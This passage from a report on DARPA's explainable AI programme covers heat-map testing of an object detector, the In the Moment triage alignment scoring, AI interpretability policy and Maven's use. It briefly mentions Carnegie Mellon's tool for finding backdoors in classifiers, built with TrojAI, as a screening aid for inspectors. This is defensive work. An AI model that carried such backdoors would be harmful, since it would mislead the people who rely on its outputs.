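|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Half of the container | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Road | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

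When the road is hidden, the model still draws a box around the container but no longer labels it a truck, so the heat map is brightest on the road. The tester suspects that the model relies on roads to recognize trucks and may miss trucks that are not on roads.

One heat map can't confirm this, as Atrey and colleagues showed with game-playing agents. So the tester collects new photographs and finds that the model detects 92 of 100 trucks on roads but only 58 of 100 in open fields. The department can then tell operators not to rely on the model away from roads, without having to show them a heat map.

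This use avoids some of the difficulties that the program's teams met. A tester has time to study an explanation, can run experiments to check it, and does not have to accept or reject a single answer on the spot. But a tester can see patterns that aren't there, and a heat map with nothing suspicious in it does not prove that a model is sound.

Carnegie Mellon's tool for finding backdoors was also meant for people who inspect models. It came out of a collaboration with TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organization. Turek recommended that automated systems screen the classifiers first and that people with such tools make the final decision.

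### Decisions with no right answer

In his July 2021 briefing, Turek presented the program's results and the new problem of how to evaluate a decision when there is no right answer. In 2022, DARPA announced In the Moment, a program to study this problem, with Turek as its manager. Its main test case is battlefield triage, where a medic with too little time and equipment has to decide whom to treat first.

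Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right. In triage, two experienced medics may choose different patients without either being mistaken, so it is unclear what being right would mean for a system. Turek's alternative was to measure how closely a system's decisions resemble those of people whom others already trust. He likened this to medical imaging, where radiologists outline the same brain tumor differently. A developer can compare software with the whole range of their outlines instead of treating one as correct.

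The method has four steps:

1. Researchers write difficult scenarios with questions about what to do.
2. A group of reference decision-makers answers them. From the answers, the researchers estimate attributes of each person's decision-making.
3. The decision-maker under test answers the same questions. This can be a person, an AI system or both working together.
4. The researchers compare its attributes with the range found in the reference group and calculate an alignment score.

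Turek's slides show sample scores of 0.83 and 0.1 but no formula. A simplified version can compare the choices directly. Suppose trusted medics and two AI systems answer many versions of a scenario with three casualties:

| Treated first | Trusted medics | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier with heavy bleeding | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| Soldier with burns | 30% | 40% | 15% |
| Officer with a broken leg | 10% | 10% | 80% |

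One simple score is the sum of the smaller percentage in each row. System A gets 50 + 30 + 10 = 90 percent, or 0.90, and System B gets 5 + 15 + 10 = 30 percent, or 0.30. A commander who shares the medics' priorities would have reason to delegate to A but not to B.

This approach doesn't depend on users interpreting explanations, which caused trouble for many of the program's systems. But it gives the commander no reason for any single decision. In this simplified version, System A could even reach its score by choosing patients at random in roughly the right proportions. The medics' decisions may also share a bias, which a well-aligned system would copy. A high score covers only the kinds of situation that the researchers included, while DARPA's 2016 operator had to prepare for missions that the designers never planned for.

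In the Moment has clear links to the explainable AI program, including the same manager and Kitware's work on both. UCLA's work on robot scouts that inferred a commander's priorities had also addressed a related problem. But Turek covered the two subjects in separate parts of his briefing and did not say that disappointing results in some user studies had led to the new program.

### Interpretability and shared mental models

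The older goal returned to national policy in July 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan says that developers often cannot explain why a large language model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other areas where lives are at stake. DARPA had opened its 2016 call with much the same argument. The plan recommends that DARPA lead a new research program on AI interpretability, control, and resistance to deliberate attacks, in collaboration with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation.

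Hegseth's memo followed less than six months later. It cites the Action Plan as its basis, but none of the memo's seven leading projects is about interpretability. They include a competition to find new ways to fight with and against AI-enabled capabilities, agents for battle management, and access to commercial AI models for three million staff. DARPA can pursue the recommendation separately, so the omission mainly reflects what the department wanted most urgently from AI.

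An Air Force project is closer to the program's original idea. The DAF AI Accelerator's *Improved Human-Machine Collaboration through Explainable AI and Transparent Value Alignment* describes research on "shared mental models", which would let people and machines anticipate each other's actions. The project aims for "calibrated reliance", essentially what DARPA called appropriate trust. The researchers plan to let a person and a machine refine the concepts in an explanation together over several rounds.

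The project addresses two problems that the program left unsolved. Charles River's team had to choose understandable variables by hand for each new task, and Raytheon BBN's team concluded that fixed explanations had limited effects. However, the project's description doesn't credit DARPA, and it includes plans for experiments to test whether the method works but no results.

### Signs of operational use

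JATIC is the best evidence that the program's software reached the department's working organizations. The evidence is limited because it comes from Kitware, which supplies the software and describes broad availability across the department as a goal. It also covers only testers, and a system they have tested can still reach an operator without an explanation interface.

Other official mentions of the program add little. In May 2022, a year after the teams began publishing their retrospectives, the Pentagon's operational test office posted a summary, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022). It repeats the program's original goals in the future tense and reports no results or use of the methods.

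The department had 378 reported uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO. Of these, Maven most resembles DARPA's plan. It began in 2017, the same year as the program. Maven detects objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual or important activity, which is almost exactly the analyst's job in DARPA's call. Use of the Maven Smart System, a platform Palantir built, grew quickly across the military in 2026.

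There is no public evidence that Maven's users see explanations based on the program's methods, and outsiders have few ways to check. When Vincent asked in November 2026 who was running the Maven Smart System, Pentagon spokespersons did not answer directly.
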